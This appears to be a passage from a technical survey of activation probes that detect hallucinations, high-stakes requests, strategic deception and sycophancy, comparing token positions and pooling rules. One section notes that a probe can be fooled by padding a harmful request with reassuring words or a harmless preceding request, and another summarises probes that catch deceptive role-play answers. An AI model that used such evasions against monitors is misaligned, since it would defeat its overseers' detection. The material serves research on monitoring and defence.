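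The token after the answer, often a comma or full stop, can also draw on the complete answer. In the table above, its score is usually within a few hundredths of the score for the answer's last token. So a procedure for locating the answer can probably pick a token one position too late without much loss. Picking one too early is riskier because it may leave out the part of the name that matters. The result resembles the party stories, where the comma after a phrase stored part of the sentiment.

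The peak also depends on what information the answer tokens take from the question. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested this in 12 models with one billion to 70 billion parameters, including two Qwen3 reasoning models. They trained probes at the exact answer, then stopped every later position from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". The probe's prediction flipped for some answers, while its probability hardly changed for others. Blocking randomly chosen question words had almost no effect.

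Luo and colleagues then deleted the question and ran the models on the answers alone. Where blocking words had not changed the probe's prediction, deleting the question usually didn't either, so the probe must have been relying on something in the answer itself. These cases tended to involve more obscure subjects than the cases where blocking did change the prediction, and the models answered them less accurately.

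A probe at the exact answer therefore seems to use the match between question and answer when the subject is familiar, but for obscure subjects it may respond to features of the answer alone, perhaps an unfamiliar or unlikely name. Those features are weaker evidence of falsehood, because a wrong answer can also be a familiar name. Luo and colleagues started from Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes work better at exact answer tokens, so their work extends the explanation to newer models more than it retests the comparison between positions.

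### An answer with forty tokens of comment

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model writes:

"The capital of Australia is Sydney, a harbour city known for its opera house, its beaches and a large steel arch bridge. It has hosted the Summer Olympics once, and more than five million people live in or near it."

Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, the response has 46 tokens. "Sydney" is the sixth, and forty follow it.

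| Where the probe reads | Token | Tokens after "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | Last token of the question | Before the answer |
| Exact answer | "Sydney" | 0 |
| Token after the answer | "," | 1 |
| End of the first sentence | "." | 19 |
| Last token | "." | 40 |
| Last token if output stops after 30 tokens | "Summer" | 24 |

The forty tokens of comment after "Sydney" are all true of the city. A probe at the final full stop can detect the error only if the model has carried information about the error through this unrelated text. At "Sydney" itself, the model has just combined the question with the completed answer.

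A probe that reads only the exact answer can miss errors elsewhere in the response. If the model had correctly written "Canberra" and then invented a fact about the city, the comparison with the reference answer would still label the response correct, and so would a probe at "Canberra".

### Stopping at the first sentence

Probing the exact answer requires first locating its tokens in the response. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because it requires the correct answer as a reference. That criticism applies to string matching against the reference, which is unavailable in ordinary use. A helper model can locate the stated answer without access to the correct one, but it adds another model call to every response and can fail if the response contains two answers or none.

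Wang and colleagues suggest reading the last token of the first sentence instead, since models often state the answer in that sentence. A simple program finds the end of the sentence by scanning for the first full stop that isn't part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation or a person's initials. This needs neither a reference answer nor a second model. In the Sydney example, the token read is 19 tokens from the answer instead of 40.

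The rule was tested on five question-answering datasets with small neural-network probes. The layer was chosen automatically, based on how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. Reading the last token of the first sentence instead of the last token of the response raised the average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 0.853 to 0.869 in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

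The difference arises largely because Llama wrote longer answers than Mistral. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 30 tokens. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so the two positions were often nearly the same, while Llama often continued until it reached the limit. Some of its continuations repeated the answer or went off topic. For instance, after giving the birth date of the novelist Anne Rice, Llama started listing her books and hit the limit mid-sentence.

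Much of the gain also doesn't depend on where the probe reads. Wang and colleagues cut the sampled answers they use for semantic entropy in the same way. Semantic entropy doesn't involve a probe, yet its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.75 for Llama, while staying at 0.66 for Mistral. Cutting off runaway text apparently helps detectors in general, but helps much less when responses already end cleanly.

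The rule can also change which answer the detector judges. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No.", then stated that both were American and ended with "yes". The first sentence is wrong but the final answer is right, so a label for the full response doesn't match the text the probe reads. The rule would do badly with models that reason before answering or open with a sentence of pleasantries. All the question prompts in this study asked for the briefest possible answers, which favours the rule. Wang and colleagues did not compare it directly with exact answer tokens, so their results don't show how much of that method's advantage the rule keeps.

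### Labelling invented names, dates and citations

A biography or legal summary makes dozens of claims, too many to cover by reading only one exact answer or the end of the first sentence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead label every named person, organisation, place, date and citation. They chose entities over whole claims because an entity occupies a definite run of tokens. Extracting a claim usually means waiting for the sentence to end and then rewording it, which loses the link to particular tokens.

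To get labels, Obeso and colleagues gave models prompts that call for many details, such as biographies, court cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each response, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted both of the last two as hallucinated, so a real but poorly documented person can get the same label as an invented one.

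They checked the labels in two ways. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In passages with planted errors, Claude found 729 of the 904 errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. These mistakes affect both the training and test data, so small differences in AUROC are less reliable.

The probe is linear and reads each token's activation about 95% of the way up the model. Training must deal with the fact that one label covers several tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only "02" is wrong. If p_i is the probe's score for token i, y_i the label copied to that token, y_s the label of a whole span s, and BCE the logistic loss from ordinary probe training, Obeso and colleagues minimise

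(1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i within s)

The first sum penalises the probe's error on each token. Tokens outside any entity are labelled as not hallucinated, and those inside an entity get a weight w_i of 10 because they are much rarer. The second sum uses only the highest score in each span. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe gets feedback on every token at first and can later rely on the informative ones.

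Suppose the probe scores "born", "in", "20" and "02" at 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, and the date is wrong. Before weighting, the token-by-token loss is about 8.4, nearly all of it from the low scores on the three harmless tokens. The loss on the maximum is only about 0.1. If the date were right, the loss on the maximum would be 2.3, because one high score is enough to make the span a false alarm.

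Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. The adapters change the model, so this version isn't strictly a probe, although an extra penalty keeps the model's output close to the original. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual text, and HealthBench contains medical prompts that were not in the training data.

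| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On LongFact, the LoRA version finds 72% of hallucinated entities when it wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. In a response with 40 entities, eight of them invented, it would catch about six and raise about three false alarms. Obeso and colleagues do not consider this reliable enough for practical use. These figures cover only the spans that Claude marked. In live use, the probe scores every token, so high scores on ordinary words would add false alarms.

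Training on short answers alone is a poor substitute for this labelling. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text, however much trivia data they had. Probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia answers than probes trained on trivia. Exact-answer probes are mostly trained on short questions, so there is reason to be cautious about applying them to long documents.

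The probes also work on text that another model wrote, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on their own model's text, so they seem to detect something a model can recognise by reading, not only a trace of how the text was generated. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the entity labels but replaces the linear probe with a neural network, to capture patterns a linear probe misses.

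In long text, position can be another shortcut. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that in image captions written by models, an object's position in the caption predicts hallucination about as well as established detectors that read the model's internal signals. Many of those detectors' scores also correlate strongly with position. The result may differ for written biographies, but this is easy to check by scoring each entity by its position alone and measuring how much the probe adds.

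### When there is no exact answer

Orgad and colleagues studied only questions with clear reference answers and left open-ended tasks for later work. Some errors in those tasks have no obvious token to read.

Obeso and colleagues point out that many false statements join real entities in a false relationship. In "Alexander Fleming discovered radium", the scientist and the element are both real, and changing either name could make the sentence true, so the error doesn't belong to one name alone. In such cases, their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase, which catches more errors but makes it less clear what counts as an entity.

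An early mistake in a chain of reasoning can make everything after it wrong. A proof or a plan may not end in a number, but when a chain does, that number is an exact answer, and a probe there may detect that the result is wrong without locating the mistake. The arithmetic results show that this can work well. Obeso and colleagues also reached an AUROC of 0.86 on a set of mathematics problems by taking the highest score their linear probe gave to any token in each solution, even though the probe's training labels covered only entities.

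*DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector on growing portions of multi-step answers to exam questions in Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC rose steadily and was 4.9 points higher with the full answer than with the first 5%. The study concludes that evidence accumulates across the answer. Some of the rise could occur because the detector was trained on complete answers and the final choice may come late. Still, the AUROC would be unlikely to rise steadily if all the evidence were on one token.

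Omissions are harder to detect because the missing item has no tokens for a probe to read. Suppose someone asks which common medicines to avoid with a blood thinner, and the model lists five correct ones but leaves out aspirin. A probe could at best read the position where the model ends the list instead of adding another item. That would work only if the activations there represent that the list is incomplete, which none of these studies tests.

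A response can also mislead through true statements. If a user asks whether a supplement cures colds, a model might reply that most people who take it feel better within a week. That can be true, because most colds clear up that quickly anyway, but it suggests that the supplement works. The reply misleads because of how it answers the question, so changing one name or date wouldn't fix it.

*CORTEX* (2026), which detects hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents, gives each answer the highest score among its tokens. This method is competitive with detectors trained on whole answers, but some of those detectors do well enough that the study suggests whole-answer detection may need information beyond individual tokens. The supplement reply would score high only if at least one token's activation reflected the false implication, and a probe trained on labels for invented names gets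 no examples of that.

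## Combining the activations of every token

A detector can score every token in a text and combine the scores into a single classification, instead of reading one chosen position. This doesn't require locating an answer, so it also works on text that has no exact answer, such as a threat or a page of bad medical advice. Position still matters because each way of combining the scores gives some tokens more influence than others.

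### Five rules and one example

Let s_i = w·h_i + b be the probe's score for token i, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared reading the last token with five rules that combine all n tokens.

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ s_i |
| Maximum | max s_i |
| Largest rolling mean | The highest value of (1/T)(s_i + ... + s_(i+T−1)) over all starting positions i |
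| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ a_i s_i, with a_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ) |
| Attention probe | Σ a_i (v·h_i), with a_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ exp(q·h_j) |

The rolling mean averages each run of T neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. The softmax-weighted mean gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, by an amount that depends on its temperature τ. A very high τ gives the plain mean, and a τ close to zero gives the maximum.

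An attention probe has two trained vectors, q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and v, which determines what the token contributes to the classification. A token that is evidence for "harmless" can therefore get a large weight, whereas the softmax-weighted mean gives large weights only to tokens that score high.

Suppose a probe gives the six tokens of a sentence scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows the combined score under each rule, first for these six tokens and then with fourteen more tokens added that each score 0.1. For the attention probe, assume that v·h_i equals the score of token i, and that q·h_i is 2 at the fourth token and 0 elsewhere.

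| Rule | Six tokens | Twenty tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Largest three-token mean | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, τ = 1 | 2.35 | 1.51 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, τ = 5 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Attention probe | 1.87 | 0.93 |

The extra tokens don't affect the maximum or the largest rolling mean, but they lower every other score by at least a third. McKenzie and colleagues used a temperature of 5, but their probe may not have behaved like the row with τ = 5, because the temperature's effect depends on the size of the probe's scores, which training can change.

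*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines five selection rules for detecting hallucinations. One combines the features of all tokens, for instance by taking their mean or maximum. Two others use only the first or only the last token. The other two judge every token, or every sliding window of tokens, and flag the response if any of them is flagged. If a detector judges each token by comparing its score with a cut-off, flagging the response when any token is above the cut-off is the same as comparing the maximum score with the cut-off. A detector that highlights suspicious words this way and reports any response with a highlight therefore uses the maximum, even if nobody designed it that way. The first-token rule has almost the same limits as reading the end of the prompt, since it adds only one token of the response.

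### Pooling scores or pooling vectors

A developer can score each token and then pool the scores, or pool the activation vectors and then score the result. For a linear probe and the mean, both orders give the same number:

(1/n) Σ (w·h_i + b) = w·((1/n) Σ h_i) + b

Training a probe on mean activations takes little compute, because the developer averages each text's activations once, saves one vector per text, and trains an ordinary probe on these vectors. Once an attention probe's attention weights are fixed, averaging its token scores with those weights gives the same result as classifying the weighted average of the activations.

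A linear probe's score for the average activation equals the average of its scores for the individual tokens, but only before the sigmoid is applied. If two tokens score −4 and 8, their average is 2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88. Their separate probabilities are 0.02 and nearly 1, which average 0.51. The equality also generally fails if a neural network with hidden layers replaces the linear probe.

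Taking the maximum before applying the probe, rather than after, can change the result even when the probe is linear. For example, if a probe has weights (1, −1) and two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), the tokens score 3 and −3, so the highest score is 3. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives the vector (3, 3), which belongs to neither token and scores 0. Papers call both methods "max pooling", so the term alone doesn't show which one a study used. Here, "maximum" means the highest token score.

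Training with the maximum also takes more storage. The highest-scoring token depends on w, which changes during training, so the developer has to keep the activations of every token.

### Dilution and false alarms

The mean works badly when a few tokens carry the signal and the text is long. If k of n tokens score s and the rest score b, the mean is

b + (k/n)(s − b)

so doubling the length of the text halves the difference that those k tokens make. Averaging also reduces noise, but not fast enough to make up for this. If the scores of harmless tokens vary independently with standard deviation σ, their mean varies with standard deviation σ/√n. The gap between harmful and harmless texts, measured in units of this noise, is then

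k(s − b) / (σ√n)

If one token scores 3σ above the rest, the gap is 1 in a text of nine tokens and 0.1 in a text of 900. The gap grows with length if the property raises every token's score a little. With a rise of 0.3σ per token, it goes from 0.9 with nine tokens to 9 with 900. Averaging therefore suits properties that show throughout a text, especially in long texts.

Dilution doesn't affect the maximum, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If a harmless token exceeds the cut-off with probability p, and tokens are independent, the probability that at least one of n tokens does so is

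1 − (1 − p)^n

If each harmless token independently has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2% for a text of 20 tokens and 63% for one of 1,000. Lowering the chance to 1% for a 1,000-token text would require a rate of about 0.001% per token, and the stricter cut-off would miss more real cases. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 900 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a suspicious token at 3 standard deviations would not stand out among them.

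Neighbouring activations share most of their context, so their scores aren't independent. High scores tend to come in runs, which leaves fewer separate chances for a false alarm. If the 1,000 tokens formed 100 runs of ten that always crossed the cut-off together, the probability of a false alarm would be about 10%. The 63% illustrates how false alarms can add up over many tokens, but the actual rate depends on how strongly the scores are correlated.

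Differences in text length can also distort AUROC, even though it doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off. Long harmless texts tend to have higher maximum scores than short ones, so they can outrank short harmful texts. If harmful texts are usually longer, the same effect makes the detector look better than it is. Comparing the detector with a baseline that uses only text length can reveal this.

The largest rolling mean is a compromise between the maximum and the mean over all tokens. With a 40-token window, a single stray score of 3.0 adds only 0.075 to the window's average, while a harmful 40-token passage keeps its full average however long the text is. But the developer has to guess the length of the passage in advance, and a 40-token window dilutes a one-word error almost as much as averaging over a 40-token text does.

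### High-stakes requests

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake by the model could cause significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short training texts, half of them low-stakes, and removed those whose label could be guessed from a single word such as "trivial". The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The test data came from six other collections, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o labelled these texts too.

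The attention probe, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean did best, with only small differences between them. The last token was consistently poor. The maximum and the largest 40-token rolling mean came close to those three on a set of doctor-patient dialogues but did worse overall. The attention probe had the highest average AUROC on the development data. On the final test data it averaged 0.916, and the softmax-weighted mean was slightly ahead. The plain mean did best with little training data, which makes sense because an attention probe has twice as many weights to learn.

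McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the leading rules performed best because they use every token, and whether the stakes are high often depends on the whole conversation. That fits the noise calculation for a property that affects every token. In a medical conversation, the symptoms, the drug names and the worried tone may all raise the score slightly. Falsehood usually affects fewer tokens, because most words in a wrong answer could also appear in a correct one. So the mean's good result on high-stakes requests may not carry over to factual errors.

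*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* repeats part of the comparison on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, using the same kind of training text. On real conversations with a chatbot, a logistic regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.774 with the mean and 0.755 with attention. Both last-token probes reached about 0.69. These scores are lower than those on the larger model, but the order is similar.

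That study also found that 53% of the tokens in its training data for high-stakes requests were markers and other fixed parts of the chat format. These tokens were the same in both classes and diluted the averages, but they were easy to remove, so the study left them out. It is worth deciding which tokens to pool before choosing a pooling rule.

The attention probe's errors also show how its two vectors interact. In one example, v gives a high score to "jammer", but q puts most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classifies the request as low-stakes. A user could exploit this by adding reassuring words. Putting a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a request for instructions on harassing people in the street also lowers the score. The probe can also overreact to a single word. It classifies a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency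 exit as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" is removed.

Despite its high AUROC, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model they used as a classifier. They therefore recommend using such a probe as a first filter, since it takes little compute, and sending uncertain cases to a classifier that takes more.

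### Deception and sycophancy

The best-known results for deception come from averaging token scores. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained their probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One test used role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Their logistic regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on these scenarios, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which applied their training design to Llama-3.1-8B.

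That design puts the same true fact, cut off five words before the end, after an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The probe reads the remaining tokens, typically about six, and any of their activations may reflect the instructions.

On new kinds of text, the smaller model's probes performed best with the mean. Across two test sets combined, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.722 with the mean and 0.571 with the last token. Probes that use the difference between class averages reached 0.696 with the last token, so the last token's disadvantage depends partly on how the developer fits the probe.

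The two test sets also gave very different results. The first has only 54 examples, and its honest and deceptive answers are again identical, with only the context differing. All but one of the probes scored above 0.95 on it. In the second, the role-play scenarios, the answers differ, and the best score was 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also averaged token scores and got 0.964 on the same scenarios, so averaging alone can't explain the low score. Model size is a plausible cause, though the layers differed too. Changing the setup made a larger difference here than changing the pooling rule.

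Sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) gave the opposite result. In one example from the study's data, a professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks what the model believes. The sycophantic reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the candid reply ends in "Kyrgyzstan". Nearly all the words before the country are the same in both replies, so averaging mixes one informative token with many uninformative ones.

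Last-token probes did best here. On the training topics, both had an AUROC of about 0.98, and the attention probe reached 0.974. On the same kind of conversation about arithmetic, the best last-token probe scored 0.879, and the probes that used the mean scored lowest. The attention probe remained competitive because it could learn which tokens to weight most. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer.

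This is weaker evidence for the last token than it seems, because the replies follow a template that puts the decisive word at the end, so the last token comes right after the exact answer. The study also didn't test whether the probes distinguish sycophancy from honest agreement, which made up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples. Some of the score may therefore come from detecting any reply that repeats the user's claim.

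### Harmful requests in very long inputs

Dilution and false alarms have the largest effect when a text is much longer than the examples a probe was trained on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs. For the long tests, they placed a harmful or harmless request before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

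Their attention probes pass each activation through a small neural network before pooling and use several heads, each with its own weights. Another design, which they call MultiMax, replaces each head's weighted average with the highest token score and adds up the results:

Σ_h max_i (v_h·y_i)

where y_i is the network's output for token i and h numbers the heads. A third design slides a ten-token window over the text, takes the attention-weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest. The table gives the error rates for several combinations of training and reading rules. The overall error covers nine test sets and gives false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks.

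| Trained with | Read with | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention | Maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | Maximum | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
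| Rolling attention | Maximum | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Attention, including long inputs | Attention | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The mean and attention probes missed nearly all the long attacks. They also raised almost no false alarms on long inputs, as expected if dilution pushes every score towards the background. Kramár and colleagues chose the cut-offs using short inputs, so some missed attacks may have scored above harmless long texts but below the cut-off. These error rates don't show how much a lower cut-off for long inputs would help.

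It may seem surprising that attention fails, since it is supposed to find the important tokens. The cause is the sum in the denominator of its weights. If one token has an attention score q·h_i of z and the other n − 1 tokens score 0, the weight of that token is

exp(z) / (exp(z) + n − 1)

If all the other tokens in a text of n tokens have the same score, one token needs a score higher by the natural logarithm of n − 1 to get half the total weight. That gap is about 5.3 for 200 tokens and 13.7 for 900,000. Training on short texts does little to push scores as far apart as long texts require. Including long inputs in training fixed this, and the attention probe then missed only 1.3% of long attacks. But it also raised training costs 22-fold, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory.

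Taking the maximum over all tokens instead risks false alarms on long inputs. If tokens are independent, even a false-alarm rate of one in a million per token gives a 59% chance of at least one false alarm in 900,000 tokens. Some of the MultiMax probes flagged a large share of the harmless inputs. Others raised far fewer false alarms than this estimate implies, perhaps because most of the added text was repetitive code.

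Rolling windows avoided both failures without training on long inputs. A window of ten tokens doesn't become more diluted as the text grows, and one stray token affects it less than it affects the maximum. But the best designs had similar errors, with wide margins of uncertainty, and Kramár and colleagues say they can't recommend a single one. The ranking also depends on how each type of error is weighted, and someone who cared more about missed attacks than false alarms would rate the maximum more favourably.

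The choice of rule mattered much less when the test texts resembled the training texts. On TruthfulQA, with Gemma-2 9B, attention and the maximum both had a median AUROC of 0.94, and rolling attention had 0.93. Kramár and colleagues conclude that attention probes may be the best choice when a detector's inputs don't change much after training. A pooling rule's good score on short answers is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on long documents.

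### Training and reading at the same positions

A probe trained at one token position may not work at another, because activations at different positions have different averages and spreads. Training at the last token also doesn't constrain the scores of earlier tokens, and training on the mean constrains only the average score. For example, a text whose two tokens score −10 and 12 has the same mean as a text whose two tokens both score 1. A probe trained on the mean can therefore treat the two texts alike, even though their maximum scores are 12 and 1.

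This affects how to read Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of the last token with pooling. They tested both on truthfulness, using TruthfulQA answers, and on sentiment, using restaurant and shop reviews. They pooled only the answer or the review, leaving out the question. The table shows the AUROC at the last token and the change with each type of pooling.

| Property and model | Last token | Change with the maximum | Change with the mean |
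|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The maximum performed worse than the last token in all six cases, and each difference remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But Sadeghi and Becker computed the probe's direction from last-token activations and applied it unchanged to every token. For the mean, they computed a new direction from averaged activations, so the probe was trained and tested on the same kind of activation. They also tried the maximum with a direction computed from averaged activations, and it again never performed better than the last token. They did not compute a direction from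 every token's individual activations.

As Sadeghi and Becker point out, the result shows that a direction fitted at the last token doesn't transfer to scoring every token, but not that taking the maximum would do worse with a suitable direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad saw a similar failure when their last-token probe gave confident scores to "the" and "of". If such words score high in true and false texts alike, the maximum will often come from them instead of the token where the claim is made.

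The comparison with the mean is fairer. The small losses for truthfulness and small gains for sentiment fit the idea that a review expresses its attitude throughout, while fewer tokens determine whether an answer is true. However, none of the gains for sentiment were significant after the correction. The answers in TruthfulQA are also short, so the losses from averaging could be larger in long responses.

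The Gemini probes provide a more direct test. When Kramár and colleagues read an attention-trained probe with the maximum, its overall error rose from 3.5% to 21.9%. Training with the maximum as well brought the error down to 5.4%. They also tested a linear probe that learns from the mean but takes the highest value of a moving average when reading:

m_i = 0.5 s_i + 0.5 m_(i−1), starting from m_0 = 0

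In the six-token example, this gives 1.56, because half of the 3.0 score counts immediately. The method missed 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of the long harmless inputs and 75% of the harmless conversations about security that the team had designed to resemble attacks.

A sensible default is therefore to train a probe with the same token positions and pooling rule that the detector will use. A mismatch doesn't always increase the error, however. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with rolling attention but used the maximum at test time, its error was 2.5%, compared with 2.6% when they used rolling attention for both. The switch may have made so little difference because a ten-token window is already close to a single token. But with 20 heads, the same switch raised the error from 2.7% to 4.5%. Matching doesn't guarantee a good result either, since the 20-head probe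 that used the maximum for both training and testing had the highest overall error.

A detector meant to highlight individual words needs training on individual tokens. The tokens that state the error can get the label "false" and the rest "not false", because copying the response's label to every token would mislabel most of a wrong answer, as in the Berlin example. Obeso and colleagues' entity labels are one version of this approach. Their loss on the highest score in each span is close to how a highlighting detector processes text.

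Even careful labels can mark an error at a token where a probe can't yet detect it. In "An octopus has three arms", a labeler might mark "three" because the number is wrong, but the activation at "three" is the same as in the true sentence "An octopus has three hearts". The label should go on "arms", the first token at which a probe that reads left to right can detect the false claim.

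## Letting the detector select tokens

Labelling individual tokens takes more work than labelling whole responses, and someone has to decide which token each error belongs to. A detector can instead use response labels alone to learn which tokens matter. It scores every token, and training adjusts the scores until a few tokens in each wrong answer score higher than any token in the correct answers.

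### Multiple-instance learning

This approach is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items ("bags"), not to individual items. A positive bag contains at least one positive item, and a negative bag contains none. In hallucination detection, each response is a bag, its items are the activations at its tokens, and a positive label means the response is wrong.

The rule suits this task because a wrong answer may contain only one bad name among forty harmless words, while a correct answer should contain no token that looks like an error. The rule also avoids the contradictory labels that arise when every token gets its response's label. In the Berlin example, every token of the "Paris" sentence should score low, but the "Berlin" sentence needs only one high score, which could be on "Berlin", the comma after it or the full stop.

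When the detector selects the tokens, researchers don't have to guess in advance where the model stores the information. But a high score shows only that the detector responded to a token, which may not be the one that contains the error. For example, if wrong answers in the training data happen to use the word "reportedly" more often, the detector can separate them from right answers by scoring that word high.

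The same rule could apply to toxicity. It easily fits a response with a single slur, but it fits a threat made of individually harmless words only if at least one activation reflects the meaning of the whole threat.

### How HaMI scores a response

Niu and colleagues built HaMI (Hallucination detection as Multiple Instance learning) on this idea. A small neural network reads the activation at each token and gives it a score between 0 and 1. HaMI then averages the k highest scores in the response. For a response of l tokens,

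k = floor(0.1 × l) + 1

so an answer of nine tokens or fewer gets its single highest score, and the 13-token Berlin sentence gets the average of its top two.

Training compares hallucinated responses with correct ones. If S⁺ is the average of the top k scores in a hallucinated response and S⁻ is the same average in a correct response, the main part of the loss is

1 − S⁺ + S⁻

Suppose the two highest scores in the Berlin sentence are 0.8 at "Berlin" and 0.6 at the comma, and the two highest in the Paris sentence are 0.3 and 0.1. Then S⁺ is 0.7, S⁻ is 0.2 and the loss is 0.5. Training raises the two scores in the Berlin sentence and lowers the two in the Paris sentence. The other 11 tokens in each sentence have no direct effect on this part of the loss. HaMI then selects the top two again using the updated scores, so the selected tokens can change throughout training. In the correct sentence,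 training always lowers the scores of the tokens that most resemble errors, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

A further term in the loss penalises differences between neighbouring scores:

(f(h_i) − f(h_(i−1)))²

where f(h_i) is the score at token i. A jump from 0.1 to 0.9 between two tokens costs 0.64, but only 0.32 if an intermediate token scores 0.5. Niu and colleagues added this term because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. It fits the finding that the token after an answer is nearly as informative as the answer's last token. But it also penalises a sudden rise at the word that makes a claim false, which is where a detector should react. Their ablations don't test HaMI without this term, so its contribution is unknown.

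### Weighting by agreement between samples

HaMI can also use a measure of the model's confidence. Before scoring, it multiplies each activation by a number:

h′ = (1 + λP)h

where λ is 1 by default. In the version that worked best, P is the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning as the answer under test. If five of six samples agree with it, every activation in the answer gets a factor of 1.83. If no other sample does, the factor is 1.17.

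*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) explains why stretching an activation helps. In trained HaMI detectors, longer activations get lower hallucination scores on average. Correct answers get stretched more because other samples agree with them more often. On TriviaQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average share of agreeing samples was 0.93 for correct answers and 0.45 for hallucinated ones. The correct answers' scores were also more sensitive to stretching.

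Hallucinated answers lose some of their score too, which is the wrong direction for them. Fujikawa and Sato therefore derive a condition for the average margin to grow, where the margin is how far a response's score lies on the correct side of the boundary. If stretching lowers the scores of correct answers γ times as much as those of hallucinated ones, on average, the condition is

(number of correct answers) / (number of hallucinated answers) > 1/γ

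The condition held for all twelve combinations of model and question set. It came closest to failing for LLaMA-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, where γ was 2.57 and the ratio was 0.52, above the required 0.39. However, a larger average margin doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC.

The weighting gives every token the same factor, so it adds information about the whole answer. It is also slow. Niu and colleagues estimate that sampling the answers and comparing their meanings takes about 8 seconds per question with LLaMA-3.1-8B and 46 seconds with LLaMA-3.3-70B.

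### What HaMI gains from selecting tokens

Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. They trained it on about 1,900 answers per dataset and tested it on about 400. The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets.

| Model | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA | HaMI, unweighted | HaMI, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.845 |
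| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.790 | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.874 |
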